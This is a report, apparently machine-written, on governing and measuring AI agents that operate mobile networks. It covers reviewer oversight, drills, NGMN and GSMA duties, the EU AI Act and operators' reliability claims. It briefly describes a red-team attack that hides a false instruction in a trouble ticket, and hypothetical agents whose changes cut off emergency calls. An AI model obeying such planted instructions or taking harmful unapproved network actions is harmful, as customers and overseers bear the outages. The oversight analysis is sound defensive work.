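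Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers train agents on users' approvals, quick approvals by tired reviewers will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. An operator should therefore ask its supplier whether approvals are used in training and, if so, exclude any given within a few seconds.

### Explanations, drills and enough staff

The evidence for explanations, a popular remedy, is disappointing. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants valued explanations and spent more time looking at them, but the explanations didn't significantly change how many suggestions they accepted or how confident they felt. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites an earlier study of over 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even wrong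 ones.

Software engineers reacted differently in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026). They trusted the AI most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they also rejected more of its recommendations. The researchers had checked the accuracy of the recommendations beforehand, so the extra rejections don't show that the engineers became better at catching errors. For a network engineer, the most useful explanation is probably a fact she can check, such as when the router was changed and when the data loss began.

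Warnings help a little. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified images of dark and light cells with help from a simulated AI system that was wrong on one type of image. On those images, people who had been warned made errors 32 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for people who hadn't. In a second phase, the rates were 15 per cent with a warning and 24 per cent without, but people who had never had AI help made errors only 6 per cent of the time.

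Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. An operator could plant 20 false proposals a month and block any that are approved from reaching the network. Reviewing all 20 would take only 80 minutes. If reviewers caught 15, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent, so the operator would need several months of results for a good estimate. The test should measure the process rather than individual engineers, who might otherwise reject sound proposals to protect themselves.

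To preserve skills, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. An engineer who fixed one fault a week unaided would handle about 50 a year, on top of the five the agent already passes to her. Customers may wait longer for some of these repairs, so the operator should choose minor faults or replay old ones on a digital twin. Engineers also need a separate drill for taking over from an agent. The operator could stop an agent halfway through a simulated outage and time how long the engineer takes to list its unfinished changes correctly. These remedies are plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues draw them mainly from research on other kinds of automation, and operators would have to test them in their own NOCs.

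Who gets an agent first also matters. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), two researchers working in a security operations centre used an agent for their own alerts until they were comfortable relying on it. They then introduced it only to experienced analysts, who are the most likely to notice when an agent is wrong. The analysts kept the final decision.

Software may help each engineer supervise more agents, but perhaps not many more. In the drone experiment in *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025), operators thought they could manage 7.54 drones with an advising agent and 6.83 without it. This gain of about 10 per cent is based on their own estimates.

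Operators will be tempted to keep only the staff they need on an ordinary day, which would leave them short of engineers when they have to switch their agents off. Suppose agents clear 900 of 1,000 daily faults, and people spend 20 minutes on each of the other 100. Five engineers could just about do that. Then a storm causes 3,000 faults on a day when the agents are off. Handling them all by hand would take 1,000 hours, and no operator can keep enough engineers in reserve for that. If staff deal only with the 150 most serious faults and leave the rest to older scripts or the next day, the work takes 50 hours, which needs about seven engineers. The operator therefore has to decide in advance which faults can wait, and it needs at least two more engineers on call who have practised without the agents. It also needs a way to reach them when its own network is down.

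## Who is answerable, and what do law and responsible AI governance require?

If an agent's change cuts off mobile service to a city, the operator has to answer for it. NGMN holds operators accountable for every action their agents start, even when several agents work in turn to repair a fault. Customers and regulators therefore don't have to work out which agent made the mistake.

It settles less about who is responsible inside the company. In the motorway example, responsibility for a bad router change could fall on the transport team that owns the router, the team that runs the agent, or the manager who let it act alone. At its level 1, NGMN's March report calls for named owners of data, security and the software platform, and at level 2 for a chart of who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. These people answer for the model, but somebody also has to answer for what it does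 to the router. Soldani and colleagues want a named owner for rollback, which is a good place to start because that person has to know, before a change is made, how to undo it.

### Operator, vendor and cloud provider

In September 2026, Fierce Network asked Nokia, Ericsson and Samsung who controls an agent that changes a live network. All three said the operator must set the policies, permissions and risk limits. Together with NGMN's guidance, their answers suggest roughly this division:

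| | Operator | Equipment or software vendor | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and risk limits | Sets them | Builds the controls that enforce them | No say |
| Approval of actions | Decides which need a person, and whose approval counts | Supplies the approval tools | No say |
| Agent and model | Tests them on its own network | Designs, documents and repairs them | May supply the model |
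| Computing | Decides where data may go | Supports its own software | Keeps the service running |
| Records | Keeps them and can read them | Makes the agent log what it does and why | Logs its own platform |

Ericsson's Akhil Gokul told Fierce Network that where a model runs is separate from who governs the network. That is true in principle, but a cloud provider can still force the operator to change its agent by retiring a model version. Nokia's Oguz Sunay warned of a related lock-in, in which a supplier gains influence by holding the models, policies and network knowledge behind an agent's decisions. That supplier could then affect the network more than the company that hosts the core does.

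Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa thinks operators can buy much of the technology but should own the agent's cycle of reasoning, acting and observing, along with its memory and guardrails. Soldani and colleagues also want operators to own their network data and operations support systems, license large language models under contractual protections, and buy hardware and cloud computing as commodities. This approach is easier for their employer, Rakuten Mobile, which already controls most of its software, than for an operator that buys a complete package from one vendor.

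The vendors' answer also suits them, since a supplier that puts the operator in charge can more easily blame the operator afterwards. They were less definite about who pays for an outage. Nokia and Ericsson said that would depend on how the operator deployed the agent, the authority it gave the agent, the contract, the law and the facts of the incident.

A contract can shift some of the cost of an outage to the vendor. Suppose an outage costs an operator 40 million euros and the contract caps the vendor's liability at the annual fee of 5 million. Even if the vendor accepts full blame, the operator bears 35 million. The vendor may also argue that the agent stayed within the limits the operator had set. To answer that, the operator needs records of the model version, the instructions, the limits in force and the commands the agent sent.

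An operator can't contract away its duties to its regulator or its duty to carry emergency calls. Some contract terms are therefore worth more to it than a higher liability cap, including access to the agent's logs, notice before model updates, and a contact available at any hour to help disable the agent.

### What NGMN asks for at each level

NGMN's March report attaches governance duties to each of its five AI adoption levels. The duties are guidance, so no one can fine an operator for ignoring them. The last column of the table is an assessment of how each set of duties might help an engineer on a night shift.

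| NGMN level | Main governance duties | Use during a fault at night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model cards, removal of personal data, filtering of outputs, human review | Shows the model's known weaknesses |
| 2 | Manual approvals, tests before use, an audit trail of model and prompt versions | Shows which version is running and what changed |
| 3 | Automatic policy checks before release, red-team exercises, a model governance board | Keeps some unsafe versions out of the network |
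| 4 | Automatic gates for new versions, data protection impact assessments where needed, vendor commitments on safety fixes | Gives her a vendor to call, if the contract covers nights |
| 5 | Outside audits, third-party attestations, exercises with failing models | Gives her practice with a failed agent |

At level 3, automated policy checks in the release pipeline block any new model or prompt that fails tests of quality, bias or safety. In a red-team exercise, staff attack their own system, for example by hiding a false instruction in a trouble ticket. The attestations at level 5 are statements from outsiders about where software came from and what it contains.

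Between levels 2 and 4, approval of new versions moves from people to automatic gates. At level 4, agents also begin to repair faults on their own, so an agent that acts alone could receive a new version that no person approved. Automatic approval may be safer than hurried manual approval if the tests are good. The people who write the tests then carry much of the responsibility, and NGMN doesn't say who should write them.

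The impact assessment at level 4 is a data protection impact assessment, which examines risks to people from the use of their personal data. It could find a leak of customers' locations, but it wouldn't normally examine whether a router change might cut off calls. NGMN's closest equivalent for outages is to add a model risk score to the work of the change advisory board, which reviews planned changes.

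The vendor commitments probably come too late, because by level 4 an operator may have built its night shift around one supplier's agent and have little bargaining power left. The operator would do better to negotiate these commitments before the first live use, at level 2.

NGMN also admits that the industry lacks detailed frameworks for governing agents from their introduction to their retirement. An operator that meets every duty in the table would still have to write many of its own rules.

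### GSMA's roadmap for responsible AI

GSMA's Responsible AI Maturity Roadmap covers all of an operator's AI, from recruitment to the network. GSMA (2024) developed it with operators, using insights from the consultancy McKinsey. GSMA's web page *Navigating the Path of Responsible AI* still presents the roadmap's four levels: Foundational, Evolving, Performing and Advanced. The page lists 24 operator groups as adopters, including BT, Orange and Vodafone, but doesn't give the level any of them has reached.

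An operator first needs published principles, defined roles, a register of its AI uses and basic criteria for choosing suppliers. GSMA's *Step by Step Guide* (2024) adds training so that purchasing staff can apply those criteria. None of these measures restricts what an agent can do to a router. Operators begin developing plans for responding to AI incidents at the Evolving level and have documented plans at the Performing level. All existing and future supplier contracts include responsible-AI clauses only at the Advanced level.

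GSMA expects operators with bigger AI ambitions to reach higher levels. Its scale of ambition runs from off-the-shelf tools for internal use, through autonomous systems deployed internally, to autonomous decisions that affect customers. A network agent could fit either of the last two categories. Its users are the operator's own engineers, but its mistakes can cut off customers. Classing it as customer-facing is safer, because an operator that classed it as internal could aim for a lower level and let it act before finishing an incident plan.

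The overall score can also hide a dangerous gap. Assessors, who may be the operator's own staff, grade 20 topics and take the mean. If the levels count as 1 to 4, an operator with the top grade in 16 topics and the lowest in all four technical controls would average 3.4, between Performing and Advanced, even though its technical controls were ad hoc and manual. GSMA also calculates a score for each of five areas, and an operator should report those too because they would show the gap.

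The roadmap covers more than NGMN's list of duties but is less specific about networks. It could help a board notice that nobody is responsible for AI risk, while NGMN's list is more useful to the people who release and run an agent.

### Is a network agent "high-risk" under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties, short of a ban, on systems it classes as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this class includes AI meant as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure. The Act takes its list of such infrastructure from an EU directive on critical entities, and the list includes public communications networks. A mobile network therefore qualifies fairly easily as critical digital infrastructure, and the dispute is about what counts as a safety component.

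ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems* notes that a component meets the Act's definition if it either performs a safety function or would endanger people's health and safety or property if it failed. The second condition could cover many network agents, since people may die if emergency calls fail.

However, recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes something narrower. It refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function, such as fire alarm controls in a data centre. An agent that steers traffic is closer to the network's ordinary machinery. The recital also excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A recital guides interpretation but can't override the articles of the Act, so both sides have an argument:

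| Agent | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket summariser | Outside | It only prepares work for an engineer |
| Capacity planner | Probably outside | Its purpose is investment, and planners decide |
| Energy saver that switches cells off | Disputed | Its purpose is saving power, but a mistake could block emergency calls |
| Agent that repairs ordinary faults | Disputed | It keeps the network working, and emergency calls depend on that |
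| Agent that detects failed emergency calls and reroutes them | Probably high-risk | Its purpose is to protect people |

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026 and, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, took comments until 23 July. PLMJ's *Classification of high risk AI systems* reports that the draft guidelines interpret "safety component" independently, in light of the Act's own definition. This gives some support to the broader reading. But the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

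The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, whether or not people are involved. An agent that recommends how to reroute emergency calls could therefore be high-risk even if an engineer approves every step.

The Act exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence a decision. A ticket summariser might qualify even if it handled emergency faults, but an agent that acts alone would be unlikely to. Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* notes that suppliers who rely on the exemption must still assess, register and monitor their own systems.

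### What the high-risk duties would demand

The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or markets it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. The provider of a high-risk agent must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and design it so that people can oversee it. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override it and stop it.

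An operator that deploys such an agent must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the agent, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. An operator with one untrained engineer watching 20 agents at night would have trouble meeting these duties.

An operator can also become the provider, by building its own agent or by turning a general-purpose one into a safety component. An operator that follows Nanjundappa's advice to own the reasoning cycle could therefore take on heavier legal duties along with more control. It should budget for the extra work, but these duties aren't a reason to leave the design to a vendor.

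According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a 2026 amendment postponed these duties for AI in critical infrastructure to 2 December 2027. For safety components of regulated products such as radio equipment, they start on 2 August 2028. Systems already in service on the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

That exception could give operators a reason to deploy agents before December 2027 and then avoid significant changes. But agents change often, and replacing the language model inside one might count as a significant change, though correcting a line in its instructions probably wouldn't. An operator that plans to replace its models regularly should assume that the duties will eventually apply to any agent in the high-risk class.

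### Telecom rules that apply anyway

Most network agents might not count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the operator must still keep its network secure, report serious outages and carry emergency calls, no matter who or what caused a failure.

| Place | Main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive | Manage risks to networks, including those from suppliers; report significant incidents | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 hours, final report within a month |
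| United States, under FCC rules | Report large outages and those that affect 9-1-1 | For large mobile outages, first notice within 120 minutes of discovery |
| United Kingdom, under the Communications Act | Protect the network's availability and security; keep emergency calls available | Report significant compromises as soon as reasonably practicable |
| Australia, under the emergency call rules | Carry emergency calls; check on people whose calls failed in a major outage | As soon as practicable |

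NIS2 covers accidents as well as attacks, because an incident includes any event that compromises the availability of a service. An operator could therefore have to report a bad change made by an agent. The directive also requires an operator's management to approve and oversee its security measures, so directors can't leave security entirely to engineers or suppliers.

In the United States, the usual threshold for reporting an outage is a duration of at least 30 minutes and a potential effect of at least 900,000 user-minutes. An outage that cuts off 30,000 people for half an hour just reaches it. An agent that repeats a small mistake in several towns could cause faults that each fall below the threshold, so the operator should keep its own count of them.

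Regulators have penalised operators for failures not known to involve AI agents. Ofcom, the UK regulator, fined BT £17.5 million in 2024 after a fault disrupted emergency calls. Optus paid more than A$12 million over a 2023 outage, partly because it hadn't checked on 369 people who had tried to call for help. Australia has since tightened its emergency-call rules. An operator that blamed its agent for such a failure would probably be asked why it had given the agent the authority to act.

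No telecom regulator is known to have issued binding rules in 2025 or 2026 specifically for AI agents that operate mobile networks. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates telecoms, published a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, but it is voluntary and covers all industries. Without such rules, operators can choose their own controls, but they may learn only after an outage whether a regulator considers them adequate.

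### At three in the morning

Suppose an agent reroutes traffic at 03:00 and emergency calls start to fail in one area. A test call reveals the problem at 03:20. If the outage is reportable in the United States, the operator has until 05:20 to send its first notice. Meanwhile, the engineer on duty has to stop the agent and restore the calls.

She needs the governance board to have decided months earlier that she may disable any agent without asking, because the board is asleep and a set of AI principles won't help her at that moment. Without that decision, she might spend 25 minutes finding a manager. If the area averages 10 emergency calls an hour, about four more would fail in that time.

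Other decisions help only if someone builds them into software. A board can rule that agents may not reroute emergency calls without approval, but an agent can still do so if its permissions allow it. At Rogers and AT&T, written procedures didn't stop poorly tested changes from going live.

Paperwork matters in the hours after an outage. The engineer can use an audit trail to find the model version and the commands it sent. If a list of deadlines and phone numbers is ready, a colleague can notify the emergency services and the regulator while the engineer works on the repair. A vendor's promise to fix safety faults within five working days may prevent a repeat, but it won't restore service that night.

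An operator can check most of this by running an unannounced drill at 03:00 in which the night engineer has to take over from the agent and reach the vendor's emergency contact. If the vendor takes 50 minutes to answer, the operator should know that before it lets the agent act alone at night.

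## Has reliability improved in live networks?

Operators take on drills, audits and incident plans because they expect agents to make their networks more reliable. Several now report faster repairs or fewer faults. But the published results don't yet show that AI agents caused these improvements, or that customers spend less time without service. Most figures come from the operators themselves, and many measure staff time, energy use or autonomy rather than outages.

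### Most operators are still below L3

In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent of respondents worked for companies at L3 or above, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*. With so few respondents, chance alone could move the result by about 7 percentage points in either direction, so the rise from 19 per cent a year earlier may not be real.

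Other surveys give similar results. GSMA Intelligence, GSMA's research arm, put more than two thirds of operators at L2 or below in a March 2026 report, summarised in TelecomLead's *GSMA Intelligence*. Accenture surveyed "a few hundred" telecom executives and placed 79 per cent of operators at L0 or L1, according to Fierce Network's *Accenture*. All three organisations place at least two thirds of operators below L3, but they disagree about how many are still at L1. NVIDIA's *Survey Reveals AI Advances in Telecom* doesn't settle this because it gives only a combined figure of 88 per cent for L1 to L3.

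Far more operators aim for L4 than expect to reach it. Telecoms Tech News reports that 81 per cent aim for L4 or above by 2030, but only 22 per cent of Accenture's respondents expected to get there by then. Earlier forecasts also look too hopeful. RCR Wireless News' *Rethinking the race to Level 4* (2025) put 4 per cent of operators at L4, with 23 per cent expecting to reach it by 2026. IBM and TM Forum's *Navigating autonomous networks* puts 6 per cent of operators at a highly autonomous level and forecasts that 22 per cent will reach L4 within three years.

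Few of these operators can have much experience with agents. In TM Forum's *How telcos worldwide are implementing AN*, almost a third of respondents had introduced generative AI into network operations, but most were still planning their use of both generative and agentic AI. TM Forum concedes that "proof points of success have not emerged to a critical mass". Any industry-wide improvement so far has therefore probably come mostly from older automation.

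### Who has reached L4, and who checked?

In November 2026 TM Forum counted 53 L4 certifications at 20 operators, up from 15 at six operators, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Asian operators hold 87 per cent of the certifications, and the most recently certified operators are True in Thailand, KT in South Korea and Viettel in Vietnam. The 20 operators have, on average, fewer than three certified scenarios each.

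The counts are hard to reconcile. Fierce Network reports that TM Forum had already presented 37 certifications in November 2025, for progress *towards* Level 4. Some totals may include scenarios that TM Forum validated at scores below 4. Bain, for example, lists validated scores of 3.6 for both AIS in Thailand and stc in Saudi Arabia. The score is therefore more informative than an operator's description of its result as a Level 4 validation.

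TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine operator Globe shows what the reviewers check. Globe submitted evidence about how it manages faults in the RAN and claimed a score of 3.41. The reviewers graded eight capabilities, from collecting data to carrying out a repair, and lowered the score to 3.23. They accepted that Globe's software collected and filtered alarms well, but found no proof that it turned business goals into targets by itself. The reviewers clearly scrutinized Globe's claim, but none of the eight capabilities covers how long customers were without service.

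The evidence was also thin on some of the most important points. Globe counted 63,054 RAN faults between January and October 2025, and 68 per cent of them were external power failures. The reviewers gave the top grade for carrying out repairs after these failures, but noted that "a concrete example would be helpful". Globe's example of a security fault was an expired digital key, a fault that hadn't occurred in those ten months.

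Globe left processing errors, such as invalid parameters, out of its evidence because they made up only about 1 per cent of its faults. This is reasonable if every fault counts equally, but counting faults that way gives very little weight to rare mistakes that can take down a whole network. The outages at Rogers and AT&T, for example, began with configuration changes.

Tests on live networks would be stronger evidence than documents. The Chinese institute CAICT has now run the first commercial test of this kind on a core network, at China Unicom. PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026), a promotional announcement, reports a score of 3.8 for fault management and a diagnostic success rate of 98.3 per cent. The testers used real operating data, comparing the number of successful diagnoses of 5G core faults each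 month with the total.

That rate is far higher than agents' scores on the hardest benchmarks, but the announcement doesn't define a successful diagnosis. Success could mean that an engineer later confirmed the cause, or only that the software produced an answer. The total may also exclude faults that went straight to an engineer. Even if all the diagnoses were right, the rate wouldn't show how many repairs worked.

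Independent laboratories have also tested products. EANTC's *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint* reports that Huawei routers and management software scored 4.0 for setting up services and 3.6 for fault management in the laboratory's assessment. An operator could use these scores when choosing a supplier, but they don't show how reliable the products are in a network with other vendors' equipment and years of old settings.

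### What China Mobile's "dark NOC" has achieved

China Mobile, which has just over a billion mobile subscribers, provides the most detailed account of a large deployment. TM Forum's *China Mobile achieves Level 4 AN in network operation center* describes how the operator and Huawei developed a "dark NOC", a network operations center that runs with almost no staff. They built copilots for particular jobs and agents for particular kinds of fault, and tried them in Guangdong and Zhejiang provinces before expanding nationwide.

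The account gives an unusually clear baseline for handling faults in the links that carry traffic from base stations to the core. In 2023 Guangdong handled 30,000 of these faults a month. Experts spent an average of 45 minutes on each, or 22,500 hours a month in total, and a fault typically took 30 to 100 minutes to resolve.

China Mobile says reaching L4 in its NOCs cut the average repair time by 30 per cent. The figure combines network faults with customer complaints, and the Guangdong project included complaints about home broadband, so the figure doesn't show how much faster the mobile network alone recovered. China Mobile also reports saving the work of 5,500 people a year, about 10 per cent of the workforce in the areas concerned.

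The "dark" NOC may still depend on people. When the radio part of the system went live in Hangzhou in 2023, more than 100 maintenance engineers used it every day, closing over 8,000 tickets a month. In April 2025 Guangdong submitted a self-assessment of fault management in its core network, with the top grade for seven of nine tasks (*ANL Assessment and evidences of China Mobile on GB1059B*, 2025). The exceptions were testing a repair beforehand and carrying it out, the tasks where a mistake can do the most damage. The trade magazine Agile Telco (2026) also considers a truly dark NOC a long way off, because few operators trust agents to run their systems alone.

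STL Partners' analyst case study *China Mobile* reports that one system built with Huawei repaired all software faults in an IP network (the routers that carry data traffic) through closed loops. The result is impressive if the record is complete, but it excludes broken hardware and cut cables.

TM Forum's *Validated Progress, Proven Value* (2025) makes the boldest claim, reporting that China Mobile cut major network faults by 80 per cent. If major faults fell by that much and each took 30 per cent less time to repair, the downtime they caused would fall by 86 per cent. Customers and regulators would surely notice such a change. But the announcement doesn't define a major fault or give the comparison's start date, and China Mobile may have prevented some of these faults by adding backup equipment.

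### Results from other operators

The Finnish operator Elisa also reports a reduction of over 80 per cent, in this case in network incidents, and attributes it to AI automation (Tomás, 2026, *Elisa says AI automation has cut network incidents by over 80%*). "AI automation" can cover software much older than language-model agents. The number of incidents also depends on how an operator groups its alarms. Suppose 100 failures used to produce five incidents each. If better software groups each set of five into one, the total falls from 500 to 100, a reduction of 80 per cent, even though the network fails as often as before. This may not have happened at Elisa, but any operator that publishes such a figure should show that it counted incidents the same way throughout.

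Telkomsel's results are smaller and easier to believe. In a trial of AI-driven predictive operations in eastern Indonesia, the operator cut lost radio traffic by 12.6 per cent and repair time by 6 per cent, Fierce Network reports. Lost traffic reflects customers' experience more closely than repair time does. If it is proportional to the number of faults and their duration, faults must also have become about 7 per cent rarer or smaller, as one would hope from prediction. However, the article doesn't give the trial's length or comparison period, and a trial that began in a stormy season and ended in a calm one could have shown the same improvement without any AI.

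In Malaysia, Digital Nasional Berhad (DNB) uses Ericsson agents to diagnose and repair RAN faults under human supervision. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* reports that TM Forum validated L4 for equipment, communications and environmental faults, three of the five categories it assessed. According to DNB, these three categories make up 98 per cent of incidents. If the categories match those in Globe's report, the other two are processing errors and security.

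The remaining 2 per cent could still cause most of the harm. Suppose a network has 1,000 incidents a year, and customers lose 500 hours of service in each of 980 incidents and 50,000 hours in each of the other 20. Those 20 would account for 1 million of the 1.49 million hours lost, or about two thirds. DNB and Ericsson intend the system to shorten repairs, but the announcement includes no measured repair time. DNB's earlier validation, in 2025, covered only the management of data throughput, according to TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum's world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy*.

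Some projects have saved energy or time, but those savings don't show whether outages have fallen. The Danish operator TDC NET has used Ericsson software to save energy in its live network since May 2024, and Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET Achieve Level 4 Autonomy Certification from TM Forum* reports that the network needs about 5 per cent less energy to carry each gigabyte. Telefónica's Brazilian business, Vivo, cut budget approval time by 60 per cent with an L4 system for planning its transmission network.

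Telefónica aims to reach L4 in Spain, Brazil and Germany by 2030, according to TelecomTV's *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking*. Vodafone rated the autonomy of its own fault and incident management at 3.4, according to GSMA's *Making autonomous networks real*. It used TM Forum's method and had help from the consultancy Capgemini. The score doesn't measure how often the network fails.

Other operators limit what their agents may do. At the Australian operator TPG Telecom, agents collect information about faults for call-centre staff and recommend repairs. iTnews' *TPG Telecom wants customer-triggered AI agents* reports that churn, the rate at which customers leave, fell by around 40 per cent in the groups where TPG used the agents. Customers may have stayed because staff explained the fault to them, even if it lasted as long as before. The comparison also depends on how TPG chose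 the groups.

Rakuten's experience suggests that putting L4 systems in place doesn't remove doubts about the models. In TelecomTV's *Rakuten Symphony on the real journey to Level 4 autonomy* (2026), Gaurav Jain of Rakuten Symphony, Rakuten Mobile's software affiliate, says that the company has the process and software for L4 in its NOC. He still worries about how many tokens the models consume, and says that available models are "only up to 80%". If he means that they are right 80% of the time, an agent handling 1,000 faults a month would misjudge 200 of them.

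### How strong is this evidence?

| Operator | Main result | Who checked it | What it covers | Shows service time customers lost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | Repair time down 30% | Self-reported | Faults and complaints together | No |
| Telkomsel | Lost traffic down 12.6% | Self-reported | One region, in a trial | Partly |
| Elisa | Incidents down over 80% | Self-reported | Network incidents | Not by itself |
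| China Unicom | 98.3% of diagnoses successful | CAICT, on live data | Diagnosed faults in the 5G core | No |
| DNB | L4 in three fault categories | TM Forum, from evidence submitted to it | 98% of incidents, by DNB's count | No |
| TPG Telecom | Churn down about 40% | Self-reported | Selected groups of customers | No |

Telkomsel has the most relevant measurement and China Unicom has the strongest outside check, but no operator in the table has both. Deutsche Telekom's counts of repairs and event adjustments don't measure reliability.

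The effect of an agent is also hard to separate from that of the automation around it. A system that predicts faults, groups alarms and restarts equipment may contain one language model and 50 older programs. To measure the agent's contribution, an operator would have to switch off only the agent in some areas and keep everything else the same. None of the results above comes from such a comparison.

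In an executive survey for McKinsey's *Telcos' AI inflection point*, more than half of telecom operators said they were deploying agents in at least one part of the business, but only 12 per cent reported a sizable impact from AI. The question about impact concerned value to the company, so an operator could have had fewer outages without reporting a sizable impact. But most savings from fewer outages should eventually appear in the accounts.

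### Faster repair can hide more frequent faults

Repair time is the most common reliability figure in these announcements, but it is only half of what determines downtime. Suppose a part of the network runs for 1,000 hours on average before it fails, and each repair takes 4 hours. The share of time it is out of service is:

repair time ÷ (running time between faults + repair time) = 4 ÷ 1,004, or about 0.4 per cent

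Over a year of 8,760 hours, this comes to about 35 hours of downtime. An agent that cuts repair time by 40 per cent reduces the total to 21 hours. But if the agent's own mistakes cause additional faults, so that one now occurs after every 600 hours of running, the whole gain disappears:

| | Running time between faults | Repair time | Faults a year | Downtime a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent | 1,000 hours | 4 hours | 8.7 | 35 hours |
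| Faster repair | 1,000 hours | 2.4 hours | 8.7 | 21 hours |
| Faster repair and more faults | 600 hours | 2.4 hours | 14.5 | 35 hours |

In the last case, the operator could truthfully say that it repairs faults 40 per cent faster, but its customers would have as much downtime as before, spread over almost six more interruptions a year.

A cut in repair time does not improve availability if the running time between faults falls by the same percentage. China Mobile's 30 per cent improvement would be cancelled out if faults became 43 per cent more frequent, and Telkomsel's if they became about 6 per cent more frequent. Small improvements in repair time are therefore weak evidence of better reliability unless the operator also reports how often faults occur.

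Average repair time can rise when an agent helps and fall when it does harm, so an operator that uses it to choose between agents can pick the wrong one. Suppose a network has 90 easy faults that take 1 hour each to repair and 10 hard ones that take 10 hours each, for a total of 190 hours and an average of 1.9. If an agent prevents half of the easy faults, the total falls to 145 hours, but the average rises to 2.6 because hard faults now make up a larger share. If a different agent prevents nothing and causes 100 extra faults of 6 minutes each, the total rises to 200 hours while the average falls to 1.

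Measured repair time also depends on when the clock starts. TM Forum points out that the same repair time means workload to operations staff and waiting time to customers. If an agent opens a ticket 20 minutes sooner but service returns at the same moment as before, the ticket shows a repair time 20 minutes longer, even though customers wait no longer than before.

### Could official outage statistics show an effect?

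Regulators' figures are poorly suited to checking operators' claims about the benefits of agents. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes a yearly summary of significant telecom incidents reported by national regulators. The summary doesn't name the operators, so readers can't use it to compare those that have agents with those that don't. In the United States, the FCC generally keeps operators' outage filings confidential.

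Most of the faults that agents repair are also too small to report. A fault that cuts off 500 people for two hours amounts to 60,000 user-minutes, a fifteenth of the usual US reporting threshold. An agent could halve the duration of thousands of such faults without changing the official count of outages.

Large incidents appear in the count, but there are too few to show a modest improvement. Suppose a country has 30 reportable incidents a year. Agents run in a third of its networks and prevent 30 per cent of the large incidents there, so the national total falls to 27 on average. Even without agents, the total would often vary by chance between about 19 and 41. Being reasonably confident that the drop was real would require about 24 years of figures from before the change and 24 from after. Pooling ten such countries would reduce this to about two and a half years before and after, but new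 reporting rules or a run of bad storms could easily produce a difference of the same size.

Counting customer-hours lost instead of incidents makes the results even less stable. If all 12 million Rogers customers were without service for 26 hours, that one outage accounted for 312 million lost customer-hours, as many as 312,000 faults that each cut off 500 people for two hours. A country's total for any year therefore depends heavily on whether it had an outage of this size.

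Official figures are therefore more likely to show a serious failure by an agent than years of small improvements. Even that failure might be hard to identify as the agent's, because ENISA has traditionally sorted incidents into system failures, human errors, natural events and malicious actions, and an agent's bad decision doesn't clearly belong to any of these. Regulators could easily fix this by asking operators whether software made the last change before the outage and whether a person approved it.

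How outages are categorized also matters to the argument for automation. TM Forum claims that human error during changes causes the overwhelming majority of outages, but it cites no statistics. In ENISA's reports, system failures have long outnumbered human errors. Both could be partly right, because a software crash after a badly planned change might be classified as either. If changes are the main cause, agents could help by avoiding typing errors and skipped tests. But they would also make many more changes, each of which could cause an outage.

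### What operators would have to publish

Four figures would answer most of these questions:

| Figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Customer-hours lost | Customers without service × hours, added up over all incidents |
| Change-failure rate | Changes that did harm ÷ all changes, separately for agents and engineers |
| Agent-caused incidents | Incidents that an agent started or made worse, by severity |
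| Overrides | Agent actions that engineers rejected, stopped or reversed ÷ all agent actions they could have overridden |

An operator should publish all four, because any one alone can mislead. Suppose engineers make 10,000 changes a year, of which 20 do harm. Agents then take over and make 60,000 changes a year, of which 60 do harm. The failure rate has halved, from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the number of harmful changes has tripled. Whether using agents is worthwhile depends on how many customer-hours the other 59,940 changes saved.

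Override rates are the hardest to interpret. If engineers override 1 per cent of an agent's actions, the agent may be very good, or the engineers may be too busy to check. The rate is more informative if the operator also reports how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Even without that figure, a sudden rise in overrides is a useful early sign that a new model version behaves differently.

Operators already have enough data on small faults. Globe had 63,054 faults in ten months. If they were independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 500, or 0.8 per cent. Storms and power cuts cause faults in groups, so the real variation is larger, but an operator of that size could still detect a moderate improvement within a year. It would have to report power failures separately, because if a more reliable electricity supply reduced them by 30 per cent, Globe's total would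 drop by about 20 per cent without any change in its software.

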